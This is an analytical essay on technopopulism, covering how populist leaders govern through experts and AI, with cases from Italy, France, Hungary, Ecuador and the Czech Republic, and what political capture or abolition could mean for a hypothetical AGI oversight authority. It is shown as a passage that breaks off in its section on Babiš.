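# Technopopulism: populist leaders' use of technocratic and AI tools, and what it means for an AGI authority

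## Populism, technocracy and the bodies that stand between rulers and voters

Technopopulism is politics that appeals both to "the people" and to competence at solving problems. The "techno" refers to technocracy, or rule by experts, rather than technology. Several populists have governed through economists and managers, and lately through technology companies and artificial intelligence (AI), despite their reputation as enemies of experts. Their record matters because any agency that governments set up to oversee the most advanced AI will be a body of experts, and a populist government may one day inherit it.

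### Populism

The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde, in *Populism in Europe*, defines populism as a "thin-centred ideology" whose followers see society as split into two homogeneous and hostile camps, the pure people and the corrupt elite, and want politics to express the people's general will. By "thin-centred" he means that populism, unlike liberalism or socialism, contains few ideas of its own about the society its followers want to build. Populists borrow their views on property, welfare and rights, often from nationalism or socialism. Mudde still calls populism an ideology rather than a style because he thinks it is more than a way to win power.

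In *The Trump Era*, Jan-Werner Müller (2017), a political theorist at Princeton, instead emphasises populists' claim that they alone represent "the real people". He argues that criticising elites is normal in a democracy, but that this claim goes further. It implies that populists' rivals are illegitimate, and that citizens who disagree may not belong to the people at all. When Nigel Farage, then a leading campaigner for Britain's exit from the EU, celebrated the referendum as a "victory for real people", he implied that the 48 percent who had voted to stay were not quite real people. Donald Trump told a rally in 2016 that "the other people don't mean anything". Populists can maintain their claim even after losing an election by saying that somebody silenced the majority.

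Bernie Sanders, the US senator who campaigns against billionaires and Wall Street, might count as a populist under Mudde's definition, but Müller does not consider him one. In a 2025 interview with Jonny Thakkar of the magazine The Point, Müller pointed out that Sanders has never called a Wall Street employee un-American, whereas Hugo Chávez claimed to be the unique representative of Venezuela's "socialist Bolivarian people" and so counts as a left-wing populist. The two scholars agree on most other cases, and their definitions can be roughly combined by defining populism as the claim to speak for one true people against a corrupt elite.

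### Technocracy

Technocracy is rule justified by expert knowledge of the right answer rather than by votes or bargaining. *Will vs. Reason* (Caramani 2017) describes voters handing authority to experts, who work out the general interest by reasoning. *Varieties of Technocratic Populism around the World* (Guasti and Buštíková 2020) distinguishes technocracy, a logic of governance, from bureaucracy, a mode of governance. Civil servants who carry out an elected minister's programme are bureaucrats. They become technocrats when they or the minister defend the programme by saying that experts have found it to be the correct one.

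Italy had a government of this kind from November 2011. Italian ten-year bonds then paid 5.19 percentage points more than Germany's, and few people in Italy or abroad believed that Silvio Berlusconi's government could narrow the gap. Mario Monti, a university president and former European commissioner, replaced him without standing for election. Monti chose a cabinet with no party politicians, which the Italian press nicknamed the "government of the professors". Pepper Culpepper (2014) shows in *The Political Economy of Unmediated Democracy* that Monti justified his measures by saying that the markets required them and that everyone had to share the pain.

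### Mediation, and two ways to cut it short

Parties, parliaments, courts, the press, and associations such as trade unions stand between rulers and voters. They turn conflicting interests into decisions, which is called mediation. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti write in *Populism and Technocracy* that a party mediates by moulding its supporters' particular interests into a view of the common good, which then competes with other parties' views. The winning view is legitimate because elections and parliamentary debate produced it, and nobody has to show that it is true. They call a regime that works this way party democracy.

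Pensions are a good example, because no calculation can settle who should bear the cost of an ageing population. In January 2023 Emmanuel Macron's government adopted a bill to raise the French retirement age from 62 to 64. By mid-April the unions had organised 12 nationwide protests, according to an Associated Press report in Khaosod English, *France's Constitutional Council Approves Higher Pension Age* (2023). Economists also attacked the plan publicly. Esther Duflo, a Nobel laureate, argued that the poorest would pay for the savings first. Most voters meet such arguments through the press. In March the government used a constitutional provision to pass the bill through the lower house without a vote, and in April the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the reform, according to DW's *French top court upholds Macron's retirement age hike*. The Council also rejected a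 request from members of parliament for a referendum.

This was poor mediation. In Verfassungsblog's *A Conservative Constitutional Council Watching over a Conservative Constitution* (2023), the legal scholar Thomas Perroud complained that the government had given wrong estimates of the reform's effects on some groups and had used every available tool to shorten debate, and that the Council had not objected. The reform's opponents got another chance after the 2024 elections, which left no party with a majority. By December 2025 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, needed Socialist votes for his social security budget, and the Socialists demanded in return that the reform be suspended. The Assembly first agreed by 247 votes to 234, Mark Hallam (2025) reported in *France*, and a week later adopted the final text by 247 to 232, according to Firstpost. The suspension runs until January 1, 2028,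 according to The Connexion's *French MPs pass 2026 social security budget*.

A technocrat shortens this path by skipping the negotiation. Monti's pension reform of December 2011 raised the retirement age for women in private employment, with further rises to follow, and ended inflation adjustment for pensions above €1,400 a month. An earlier technocratic government had negotiated its 1995 pension reform with the unions, and its labour minister had offered them "non-stop meetings". Monti's ministers instead told each union separately what they had decided. The three main union confederations called a joint public-sector strike but won no concessions.

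The speed damaged the government's claim to competence. Some workers had already taken early retirement and were now too young for a pension. The government first put their number at 65,000. The unions said 400,000, and the state's own social security agency later estimated 390,000. Culpepper notes that unions had given the governments of the 1990s public consent and better information about what would go wrong, and Monti went without both. But he still needed votes in parliament, and once the fear of bankruptcy eased, the parties there forced him to weaken his plans for taxi drivers, pharmacists and the labour market.

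A populist with a large majority has less reason to avoid parliament. Courts are the bigger obstacle, since judges can block what he says the people want. In Hungary in 2010, for example, Viktor Orbán's government announced on October 13 that it would divert workers' compulsory payments to private pension funds into the state's accounts for 14 months. That same month, the Constitutional Court struck down a different budget measure, a 98 percent tax on public-sector severance pay. The ruling suggested that the pension plan might be next, according to Political Capital's *Constitutional Court Curtailed*, and on October 26 Orbán's party, Fidesz, introduced an amendment to curb the court. Parliament passed it on November 16, with 261 of 386 members in favour, and promptly reinstated the severance tax. The court could now strike down budget laws only for violating basic rights, according to OSW's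 *Hungary* (2010), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre.

The pension law followed on December 13. A second OSW analysis, *Hungary* (2010), estimates that it moved savings worth about a tenth of Hungary's annual output to the state. Workers could keep their private accounts if they applied by the end of January, but they would then stop earning years towards a state pension. About 3 percent applied, according to The Orange Files' *Nationalization of Private Pension Funds*. Orbán's immediate motive was money, since he had to meet a European deficit limit. A government with different politics might have wanted the same funds, but the way he treated the body meant to check him was populist.

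### The common view: populists reject experts

Most commentary treats populism and technocracy as opposites, and so do politicians. Marine Le Pen campaigned in France against a "European technocracy", and Monti co-wrote a book in 2012 that blamed populists for short-sighted policy. Scholars have often agreed. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti cite Vivien Schmidt, who described populism as "politics without policy" and technocracy as "policy without politics". The disagreement is real, since a populist leader says he knows what the people want, while a technocrat says that what they want is a poor guide to what would be good for them. Even Caramani, who treats both as challenges to party democracy in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, sees them as opposed on what representation should be.

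If the common view is right, populists who win office will attack expert bodies by ignoring their advice, cutting their budgets and closing the ones they can. An agency for advanced AI would then not last long under a populist government, which would see it as another elite institution.

Neither Mudde's nor Müller's definition requires this, however. The populist's enemy is a corrupt elite, and an expert who works for the leader can pass as a servant of the people. Social Credit, a twentieth-century Canadian populist movement, wanted voters to set the broad aims of policy and experts to devise the means. Since 2015 several theorists have gone further and argued that populists and technocrats both oppose parties and parliaments. If they are right, a populist might want to control the agency.

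### Independent agencies and an AGI authority

An independent agency is a public body whose heads a president or government cannot freely direct or dismiss. The United States has over 55 of them, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank critical of the Trump administration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, is typical. It has five members who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026).

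Congress also gave the commissioners for-cause protection, which means they can be dismissed only for reasons set out in law. For the FTC these are "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", which do not include disagreement over policy. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that when Trump dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, he gave none of these reasons and told her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The protection depends on the courts. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal, though it kept the protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

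According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions*, a fixed term alone might inhibit a president from removing an official but cannot prevent it, while a fixed term combined with for-cause protection inhibits removal more clearly. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, points out that staggered terms prevent a complete upheaval when a new president arrives but still leave the president some influence through appointments. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, so about three fall vacant during a four-year presidency (4 × 5/7 ≈ 2.9), and a president can choose a majority within one term without dismissing anyone. The design delays that majority and leaves two seats that the president's party cannot fill.

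The remaining way to influence an agency is through its budget, since an agency that depends on annual spending bills has to please whoever writes them. Congress has therefore placed some agencies' budgets outside those bills. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, for instance, gets its income from premiums that banks pay. Such funding removes agencies further from political influence "or, some would say, accountability", as Bloomberg's *How Trump Is Coming for US Independent Regulators* puts it.

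An AGI authority would be a public body with power over the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Such an authority is still mostly hypothetical. A weak one might only test new models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. A stronger one might license developers, so that nobody could train or release a model above a certain capability without permission, or order a company to restrict a model already in use. The strongest might run the most advanced systems itself.

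Some of these powers would be far more useful to a ruler than others. A testing body holds information, some of it secret, about what the strongest systems can do. A licensing body could refuse a licence to a company whose owner finances the opposition. Whoever controlled a body that ran the systems would control the systems. The FTC can block a merger, but controlling it would not give a ruler anything comparable.

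### Capture and abolition

In political capture, a ruler takes over an agency, which keeps its powers but uses them for the ruler's ends. In March 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, whom Müller counts as a populist, dismissed the central bank's governor two days after the bank raised interest rates. The bank kept its powers, and under a new governor it began cutting rates that September, as Erdoğan wanted, while inflation climbed. The label of capture will always be open to dispute, because defenders of such a dismissal can reply that voters elected the president but not the governor.

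In industry capture, an agency drifts towards serving the companies it regulates, even if no ruler ordered it. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways. In 1935 it put the commission in charge of trucking too, and for decades afterwards a new trucking firm needed a certificate that established carriers, including railways, could oppose. The commission was meant to protect customers, but by then it was protecting established carriers from competition. An AGI authority would risk the same drift because much of the expertise it needs is in the companies it would regulate.

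Abolition means ending an agency, by law or in practice, so that its function lapses or passes to another body. In 1995, for example, Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology since the 1970s. The office closed that autumn, though Congress never repealed the statute that created it.

The defences against these outcomes protect against different things, and some make another outcome more likely. For-cause protection guards officials against a president who wants to replace them, but not against a legislature that withdraws the money. Separate funding helps with the legislature, but it also makes the agency more valuable to whoever takes it over. Weak powers would make an AGI authority less tempting to seize but easier to close. Its designers therefore have to decide whether a populist government is most likely to take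 the authority over, let the AI companies have it, or abolish it.

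## How theorists came to see populism and technocracy as allies, 2015 to 2021

In 2015 two political theorists, Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti, challenged the common view that populism and technocracy are opposites in "Populism and Technocracy: Opposites or Complements?". They accept that populists and technocrats attack each other, but argue that both also oppose party democracy. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti see party democracy as the alternative to both, rather than a compromise halfway between them.

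### The two features of party democracy

Their definition of party democracy has two parts, and the first is mediation by parties. A party that wants the votes of both steelworkers and tenants cannot simply add their demands together, because lower rents and protected steel jobs may compete for the same public money. It has to fit them into a programme that both groups can support, and the groups' views change in the process. The party's members know that other parties have different views of the common good.

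The second part is procedural legitimacy, the idea that debate and votes make a decision legitimate even if it is not the best one. This lets losers accept defeat without admitting they were wrong, and lets winners see the opposition as people with different interests and values who may win next time.

To show that populists and technocrats reject both features, Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti examine one book from each side.

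### Laclau's defence of populism

They chose *On Populist Reason* (2005), by the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau, as their text on populism. Laclau defended populism, which most academics treat as a disease of democracy, and some left-wing populist movements have drawn on his ideas.

Laclau starts from unmet demands. Suppose some residents of a city want cheaper housing, others want safer streets and others want higher wages, and the government meets none of these demands. The demands have little in common until a populist blames the same elite for all of them. One demand, or one group's cause, then comes to stand for the rest, and its supporters present themselves as the whole people. Laclau calls this last step hegemony. He contrasts it with a politics in which the authorities handle each demand separately, as a welfare state might, and he thinks this removes conflict from politics.

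Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti object that the demands never change in this process. Nobody has worked out how much housing the city can afford if wages rise, and only a shared enemy holds the groups together. Laclau rejected mediation because he associated it with Hegel's belief that reason can reconcile every conflict in a higher unity. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti reply that a party doesn't need this belief, because it only has to build one partial programme among several. Laclau also had to concede that populists need the elite they want to get rid of, because without an elite to oppose, "the people" would break up into separate groups.

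Laclau's theory also leaves little room for procedural legitimacy. If one group speaks for the whole people, its opponents are enemies of the people, and there is little reason to compromise with them. His book hardly mentions majority rule or individual rights, and gives much more space to the emotions that bind a people together. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti compare this with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought that a crowd could express the people's will by acclamation, and that voting dissolved the people's unity. They admit that Laclau never went that far, but they find nothing in his theory that would stop a follower from doing so.

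### Rosanvallon and the case for impartial institutions

Their second text is *Democratic Legitimacy* by the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon, which appeared in English in 2011. Rosanvallon starts from the problem that an electoral majority is only part of the people, yet democracies treat its decision as everyone's. He wants other institutions, such as an independent civil service, central banks and expert commissions, to make up for this by representing the people as a whole. These would share power with elected representatives rather than simply take orders from them.

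Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti find both rejections here too. Rosanvallon describes parties as instruments "for enabling private interests to capture the public space", which makes them sound like lobbies and leaves out their work of building a programme. He also judges elections by how closely they match a will of the whole people that exists before anybody votes, which makes voting a rough way of finding the right answer. But if there is a right answer, some people will probably be better at finding it, and it becomes hard to explain why they should not rule.

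Laclau and Rosanvallon thus both describe elections as contests in which a part of the people claims to be the whole, though only Laclau approves of this. Neither account easily accommodates a party that sees itself as speaking for only some of the people.

Rosanvallon is the less convincing of the two examples. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti acknowledge that the choice "may seem surprising", since he presents his proposals as enriching democracy and would keep elections and parliaments. They say they chose both books because each clearly illustrates a line of thought, not as a representative sample. They also note that Rosanvallon himself links his proposed institutions to technocracy.

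Vittori and Paulis (2024), in *Experts replacing governments?*, define technocracy more narrowly. They apply the word only where experts have the power to make political decisions themselves, and they exclude independent bodies within representative systems. On their definition, Monti's cabinet of professors was technocratic, but a central bank with a mandate from parliament is not. An AGI authority would be more like the central bank. Its officials might believe they had found the one right policy on AI, or they might see themselves as carrying out a compromise between political parties. Only officials of the first kind would fit the 2015 argument.

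The method also cannot show that populists and experts will work together in practice, because a close reading of two books can only show that two sets of ideas are compatible.

### Caramani's comparison

Two years later, Caramani made the comparison more systematic in "Will vs. Reason" by asking what representatives owe voters. He starts from two models. A delegate carries out voters' instructions, which assumes that voters have the time and knowledge to give them. A trustee acts on their own judgement, because voters lack the time or knowledge, and voters then judge the results. Delegates should be responsive to what people want, and trustees should be responsible, meaning their decisions should turn out well in the long run.

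Parties try both to do what voters want and to govern responsibly. They publish a programme before the election, which binds them loosely, and answer for their record at the next election. The two aims conflict when voters want something that would do harm later. Populists resolve this conflict by promising to follow the people's will and technocrats by promising to follow reason, which Caramani sees as the main difference between them.

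But he thinks both believe that society has a single general interest, which a leader can sense or an expert can work out without the help of parties. Opposition then has no proper function, and populists assume that their opponents serve someone other than the people, while technocrats assume that anyone who opposes the correct policy has misunderstood it.

Caramani also describes populism and technocracy as unaccountable. In the populist model, a delegate who only does as the people say can blame them, or whoever obstructed their will. In the technocratic model, experts are supposed to answer for results, but voters who know too little to choose a policy may also know too little to judge it. If unemployment rises after an expert government cuts spending, its ministers can reply that it would have risen further without the cuts, and few voters can check.

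The claim about a single general interest is disputable. *Representation matters* (van der Veer and Onderco, 2025) notes that the political philosopher Stefan Rummens thinks technocracy may instead dissolve society into separate individuals. For example, an economist who adds up everyone's gains and losses from a new airport need not believe in a unified people. This weakens the parallel with populism, though the economist's method still has no place for parties or organised groups.

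### Technopopulism as a logic of competition

In their 2021 book *Technopopulism*, Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti moved from theories to elections. A passage quoted in La Nación's *Reseña* defines technopopulism as a logic that organises electoral competition by combining elements of populism and technocracy. Like the rules of a game, this logic rewards certain moves, and politicians who want to win learn to make them. In *The New Logic of Democratic Politics*, Bickerton told Ferenc Laczó that left and right still matter, but that politicians increasingly compete over who can best combine an appeal to the people with an appeal to expertise. He said that he and his co-author do not think of technopopulism as a type of regime, or as a label that fits only some politicians.

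The book has five main cases. Tony Blair's New Labour, Emmanuel Macron's movement in France and the Five Star Movement in Italy are "pure" cases, because their leaders claimed to be neither left nor right. Podemos in Spain and the Lega in Italy are "hybrids", which make the same appeals but remain on the far left and far right respectively. New Labour's 1997 manifesto shows how easily the populist and technocratic appeals go together. In it, the party called itself "the political arm of none other than the British people as a whole" and promised that "what counts is what works".

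Macron's supporters and the Five Star Movement's leader had different ideas of what counts as expertise. Macron's supporters emphasise his own ability. During the pandemic, Le Monde ran an article titled "Emmanuel Macron: The Epidemiologist President", and his entourage suggested he had learned enough to make decisions independently of the scientists. The Five Star Movement's leader preferred everyday knowledge, and said a housewife would run the finance ministry better than Monti's minister. Praising the competence of non-experts can therefore be a way of attacking experts.

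Bickerton explains this historically. From the late nineteenth century to the 1960s, western European parties grew out of social groups. In the Netherlands, each religious or secular community had its own organisations, and people's politics often matched the newspaper they read and the football club they supported. Then people became better educated, less religious and less attached to groups. Politicians no longer had organised interests behind them, so they began appealing to everybody, and by the 1990s the new logic was taking hold. The European Union contributed by letting national governments make policy together at a distance from their voters, but Bickerton regards it as more a consequence of that distance than a cause.

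He uses the theory to explain why politics has become so bitter while the parties' policies have converged. People can accept opponents who have different interests more easily than opponents they consider simply wrong, and both populists and technocrats tend to see their rivals as simply wrong.

He also thinks that technopopulism is unstable. A leader elected to serve everyone finds it hard to justify a policy that hurts some people, as Macron did when his reforms affected groups very differently. And experts have authority partly because they stand outside politics, so politicians who bring them in may use up that authority. A ruler who took over an AGI authority to borrow its credibility might likewise destroy that credibility.

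Bickerton did not see technopopulism as a threat to elections. He told Laczó that technopopulists compete for votes, and that although their logic could in principle lead beyond democracy, he had not found this in his cases. All five cases were from western Europe, however, and none had Orbán's power to amend the constitution alone. Bickerton acknowledged that the survival of democracy was a more pressing concern when seen from Budapest.

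### What the critics say

In *In the Superstate*, a 2022 review for the London Review of Books, the German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck applies the theory to Angela Merkel, who is not among the five cases. She had told voters, as a physicist, that nuclear power was safe, but decided to phase it out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Streeck attributes the decision to a change in the polls, not in physics, and to her wanting the Greens as a future coalition partner. He agrees that she was in a sense a technopopulist, since she presented herself as a scientist who solved problems one at a time, although she rarely appealed to the German people.

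Merkel's example shows that a politician can claim expertise without basing any decisions on it. It also suggests that the method has limited power to win votes. Her party's share of the vote rose at only one of the four elections she fought, from 33.8 to 41.5 percent in 2013, and had fallen to 24.1 percent by 2021, when she stepped down. Streeck adds that technopopulists seem to have trouble with succession. Merkel's would-be heir could not demonstrate her kind of problem-solving without already being chancellor.

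A concept that covers Blair, Podemos, the Lega and perhaps Merkel may be too broad. Bungacast's *The Age of Technopopulism* (2021), a note on a review in Damage Magazine, points out that on this account political conflict is now between different types of technopopulist rather than between technopopulists and, say, conservatives or socialists. Calling technopopulism a logic also makes the theory harder to refute, because a politician who appeals to neither the people nor expertise may just be following that logic badly.

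One could at least check whether such politicians lose. Under Jeremy Corbyn, Labour won 40 percent of the British vote in 2017 with an openly left-wing programme, and 32 percent in 2019, so even one party's results are mixed. Guasti and Buštíková's term "technocratic populism" is easier to apply, because it covers only leaders who claim a direct bond with ordinary people through expertise or business skill. It fits Andrej Babiš, the Czech billionaire who became prime minister, but not Merkel.

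Nationalism is another difficulty. In *Technopopulism*, a largely favourable review, Wellings argues that nationalism's connection with technopopulism matters because politicians such as Boris Johnson have exploited it. An appeal to "everybody" always leaves some people out, and nationalism often determines who they are. Two leaders could promise competent government in almost the same words while one of them excludes immigrants from the people he promises to serve. Analysing their appeals to expertise would not reveal that difference.

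Streeck disagrees with Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti most deeply about causes. They describe how parties lost touch with social groups, but he blames capitalism for breaking up the coalitions that had held the centre parties together. Conservative parties, for instance, had united business modernisers with Catholic traditionalists. International competition and women's paid employment then set the two groups against each other, and the collapse of communism removed their common enemy.

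Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti's remedy is to revive parties by giving members more control over policies and leaders. Activists usually have stronger views than leaders, so this would probably move the parties apart and give voters a clearer choice. The two cite Labour under Corbyn as a partial example, though Bickerton concedes that activists may be unlike the voters they are supposed to reconnect with politics. Streeck considers the plan wishful thinking while the economic pressures remain. He also faults Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti for overlooking trade unions, which used to settle conflicts between workers and employers that parties could not. Monti's pension reform supports Streeck's point, since Monti did not negotiate it with the unions.

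### Do voters want both?

The theories imply that some voters dislike parties and would welcome both a strong popular voice and more expertise. Eri Bertsou and Caramani looked for such voters in a survey of nine European countries. They asked about elitism (whether a knowledgeable minority should lead), expertise (whether specialists make better decisions than politicians) and anti-politics (distrust of politicians and parties). They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group respondents with similar patterns of answers.

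About 12 percent of respondents had a technocratic profile, rising to 13 to 20 percent in southern and eastern Europe. Compared with populists, technocratic respondents were better educated, trusted political institutions more and avoided the political extremes. The two groups disagreed about elitism but shared a distrust of party politics. Surprisingly, populists also expressed a strong preference for expertise.

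Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam (2024), in *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen*, found the same thing in a second survey. In December 2020 they questioned about 1,000 people online in each of seven western European countries, Australia and the United States. The table gives the percentage of each country's respondents in the three groups they focused on, starting with the country that had the largest populist group.

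| Country | Populist | Party-democratic | Technocratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Greece | 18.9 | 9.1 | 22.6 |
| France | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.4 |
| Italy | 16.4 | 8.6 | 22.6 |
| Sweden | 12.9 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| Germany | 12.9 | 16.3 | 14.4 |
| Australia | 12.5 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Great Britain | 11.0 | 14.8 | 15.8 |
| Netherlands | 5.4 | 28.0 | 17.5 |
| All nine | 14.1 | 15.3 | 16.3 |

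More than half of respondents (54.3 percent) fell into none of these groups because their answers were middling or inconsistent. Committed supporters of party democracy were a minority everywhere, and were under a tenth in Greece and Italy, which had both recently had technocratic cabinets. The survey took place during the pandemic, which may have affected what people thought of experts.

The table cannot show how many people hold both attitudes, because each respondent belongs to only one group. But the attitudes overlap within the populist group, whose members scored high on populism, anti-politics and expertise but low on elitism. They seem to want experts in government but not rule by an elite. A leader who employs experts and claims to command them on the people's behalf offers roughly that combination.

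*The technocratic side of populist attitudes* reports more direct evidence of the overlap from a Spanish survey, in which the largest group of respondents supported both rule by the people and a role for experts in politics. Supporting a role for experts is a weaker position than supporting technocracy, since a voter can want a doctor as health minister and still expect to be able to vote her out.

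There is also less evidence than is commonly assumed that populist voters reject expert institutions. van der Veer and Onderco surveyed people in five European countries about four international organisations, which usually justify their authority by expertise and neutrality. They found that populist attitudes were linked to distrust of these organisations, and technocratic attitudes to trust, only under some conditions. The links varied with the organisation and respondents' ideology, and experience of populists in power also seemed to affect them. Opinions about a national AI agency might likewise depend on who was running it.

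### From experts to machines

In *Hyperconnectivity and Its Discontents* (2022), the sociologist Rogers Brubaker extends the argument to digital technology, which he says encourages populism and technocracy together. Social media give leaders and followers a sense of direct contact, without journalists or party officials in between. The directness is partly an illusion, because the company that runs a platform decides which posts its users see. Data and algorithms encourage officials to treat social problems as technical ones that they can manage without political argument. So a populist can use digital tools to avoid the press and parties both when he speaks to voters and when he makes policy.

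Brubaker's extension explains why digital tools might appeal to a technopopulist, but not why a machine would count as an expert. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) offers one way to connect AI with technocracy. Suppose a tax office buys a system that chooses which people to audit. The system's unelected developer now influences what counts as suspicious. The paper argues that even if the company's managers make better choices than officials would, citizens whose administration depends on such systems no longer govern themselves and live under a benign form of technocracy. The technocrats in this example are the people who designed the system.

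Bertsou and her co-authors return to the question in a chapter of a 2026 handbook. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the chapter as arguing that experts and AI systems both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but that AI can make decisions harder to understand and challenge, and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. This aggravates the weakness Caramani found in technocracy, since members of parliament could at least summon Monti's ministers and ask for their reasons.

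Public opinion somewhat supports the connection. *Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI in European Full and Flawed Democracies* (2023) reports that people with a technocratic idea of democracy were more favourable to AI in government, while people with a liberal-democratic idea were less favourable. Citizens in general were sceptical about using AI for high-level political decisions. These results concern technocratic attitudes and do not show what populist voters think.

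Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti explain why a leader might borrow the authority of experts, but not why voters would grant the same authority to software, or what happens when a private company owns the expertise. A president can appoint an economist and dismiss her, and she can resign and criticise him in public. An AI system cannot resign in protest, but the company that owns it can alter it or cut off access, so a leader who governs with it may come to depend on that company.

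It is therefore hard to predict from the theory whether populists will embrace AI. A voter who wants expertise without an elite might like an AI system that appears to belong to no class or party, or might reject it as a billionaire's product. The voter's reaction could depend on the populist leader's relations with that billionaire.

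## Populist governments that ruled through experts before AI

Rafael Correa in Ecuador, Andrej Babiš in the Czech Republic and the Five Star Movement in Italy won power by attacking the political class, and then governed with professors and managers. The theorists argued that populists and technocrats both dislike mediation by parties, parliaments and associations. If so, these governments should have weakened those bodies and given experts more power. They did weaken several of them, but their experts gained less power than expected.

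### What makes expert rule populist

The 2020 journal issue edited by Guasti and Buštíková contains 11 articles on politicians and governments of this kind. By the editors' definition, technocratic populism combines a leader's direct bond with voters and an "output-oriented" approach, meaning that he asks voters to judge him by results, such as higher pensions or new roads, rather than by whether they or their representatives had a say. He also makes expertise political by claiming that it gives him the right to rule and by deciding which experts the public hears from. He replaces experts who become unpopular and appears in public beside the popular ones. Guasti and Buštíková expect such a leader to favor policies that please voters immediately over those that take years to work.

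Every government uses experts, but a technocratic populist chooses them himself, makes them answerable to him alone, and uses their authority against his rivals, whom he presents as ignorant or corrupt. In an ordinary finance ministry, a forecaster usually gets the job through a civil service procedure, parliament can question her, and the opposition can quote her figures against the minister.

Monti's government in Italy does not meet this test, because it answered to a parliament that forced it to retreat. Many ordinary advisers meet part of it. A US president picks his own science adviser and can dismiss her at will. The use of expertise against rivals is therefore the most telling sign, and leaders do this to different degrees. In *The State as a Firm*, Buštíková and Guasti (2019) name Silvio Berlusconi, Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron among the leaders who have wanted to run the state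 like a business, but note that they differ in how far they use populism to delegitimise their opponents.

### Ecuador's professor-president

Ecuador had at least seven heads of government in the decade before Correa won the presidency in 2006. He was an economics professor with a doctorate from the University of Illinois, and he had never belonged to a party. *Populismo Tecnocrático no Equador*, by the sociologist Carlos de la Torre (2013), describes how Correa governed.

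Correa put a planning secretariat, SENPLADES, in charge of the national development plan, public investment, civil service training and state reform. Earlier governments had drawn their economists from circles close to private banks and the International Monetary Fund. Correa's planners came from universities and non-governmental organisations, and they quoted ecologists and postcolonial theorists, whereas their predecessors had relied on econometric models. But they were just as sure as their predecessors that they stood above particular interests. Under their plan, Ecuador would export nanotechnology and biotechnology by 2030, although the government depended on oil and mining.

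Correa was also his own chief expert. Every Saturday he spoke on national radio and television for about three hours, with PowerPoint slides, jokes and songs. He sometimes asked the audience a yes-or-no question but rarely had a real conversation with anyone. On air he tore up newspapers that had criticised him.

Correa pushed aside many institutions and groups. He dissolved Congress and had an elected assembly write a new constitution, then lost patience with that assembly's debates too. By 2013, a new electoral formula had given his movement about three-quarters of the seats with 52 percent of the vote. He filled the courts with loyalists after a referendum in 2011. His government also treated unions, student groups and indigenous organisations as special interests that stood in the way of a modern state. From 1988 to 2009, for example, indigenous organisations had run a system of bilingual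 schools, hiring the teachers and designing the curriculum while the central government controlled the budget. Correa compared this autonomy to privatisation and moved the schools to the education ministry.

Voters who judged him by results had reason to be pleased. Social spending almost doubled as a share of the economy between 2006 and 2011, and the poverty rate fell from 37 to 29 percent. Yet poverty had fallen faster in the three years before he took office, from 49 to 37 percent, and high oil prices paid for much of what followed. Voters could not easily tell how much of the improvement was due to the planners.

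Fander Falconí's resignation suggests that expertise gave officials little protection. Falconí, a former head of SENPLADES, was foreign minister and led the negotiations on a proposal for rich countries to pay Ecuador about $3.5 billion not to drill for oil in the Yasuní national park. The donors wanted a say in how Ecuador spent the money. DW's *Under threat* (2010) reports that in January 2010 Correa accused Falconí of giving in to them and threatened to start drilling by June, and that Falconí resigned. According to the environmental group Amazon Watch, Correa had apparently not consulted the negotiators before he attacked their work on the radio. Falconí had talked openly about the planned trust fund a month earlier, without complaint from Correa. Correa relaunched the proposal within two weeks of the attack and finally gave it up in 2013.

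In another article, *El Tecnopopulismo de Rafael Correa*, de la Torre argues that charisma can coexist with technocracy in speeches but undermines it in government. His main example is a police revolt in September 2010. No planner would have advised Correa to confront the strikers in person, but he did, and he nearly lost his life.

SENPLADES outlasted Correa's presidency by two years, until his successor, Lenín Moreno, abolished it by decree in May 2019 and set up a smaller planning secretariat under the presidency. Moreno also moved some of its work elsewhere, including the design of government bodies, according to *Decree No. 732 of Ecuador (Spanish)* (2019), a summary by CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America. But *Moreno reorganiza la estructura del Ejecutivo*, from the Ecuadorian news site Primicias, lists the change among those that altered an institution's name and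 left its functions unchanged. In May 2021 the next president restored a National Planning Secretariat whose head had the rank of minister, according to CEPAL's *Executive Decree N°3 for Ecuador (Spanish)* (2021). An agency can thus be abolished in law while most of its work continues, if later governments need the work done. Governments with very different politics still need someone to plan public investment, but they may feel less need for someone to warn them that a new AI system is dangerous.

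### Babiš and the state as a firm

Andrej Babiš made his fortune with Agrofert, a Czech food and chemicals group, and founded a party called ANO, which means "yes". He promised to run the state as a firm, which appealed to people tired of corruption scandals. The comparison fails because a state has no owner to set a single aim. In a firm, the owner sets the aim and the managers find the best way to reach it, so a manager who keeps arguing after the decision is wasting time. Someone who thinks of the state as a firm is likely to see a parliament full of opponents as the same kind of waste.

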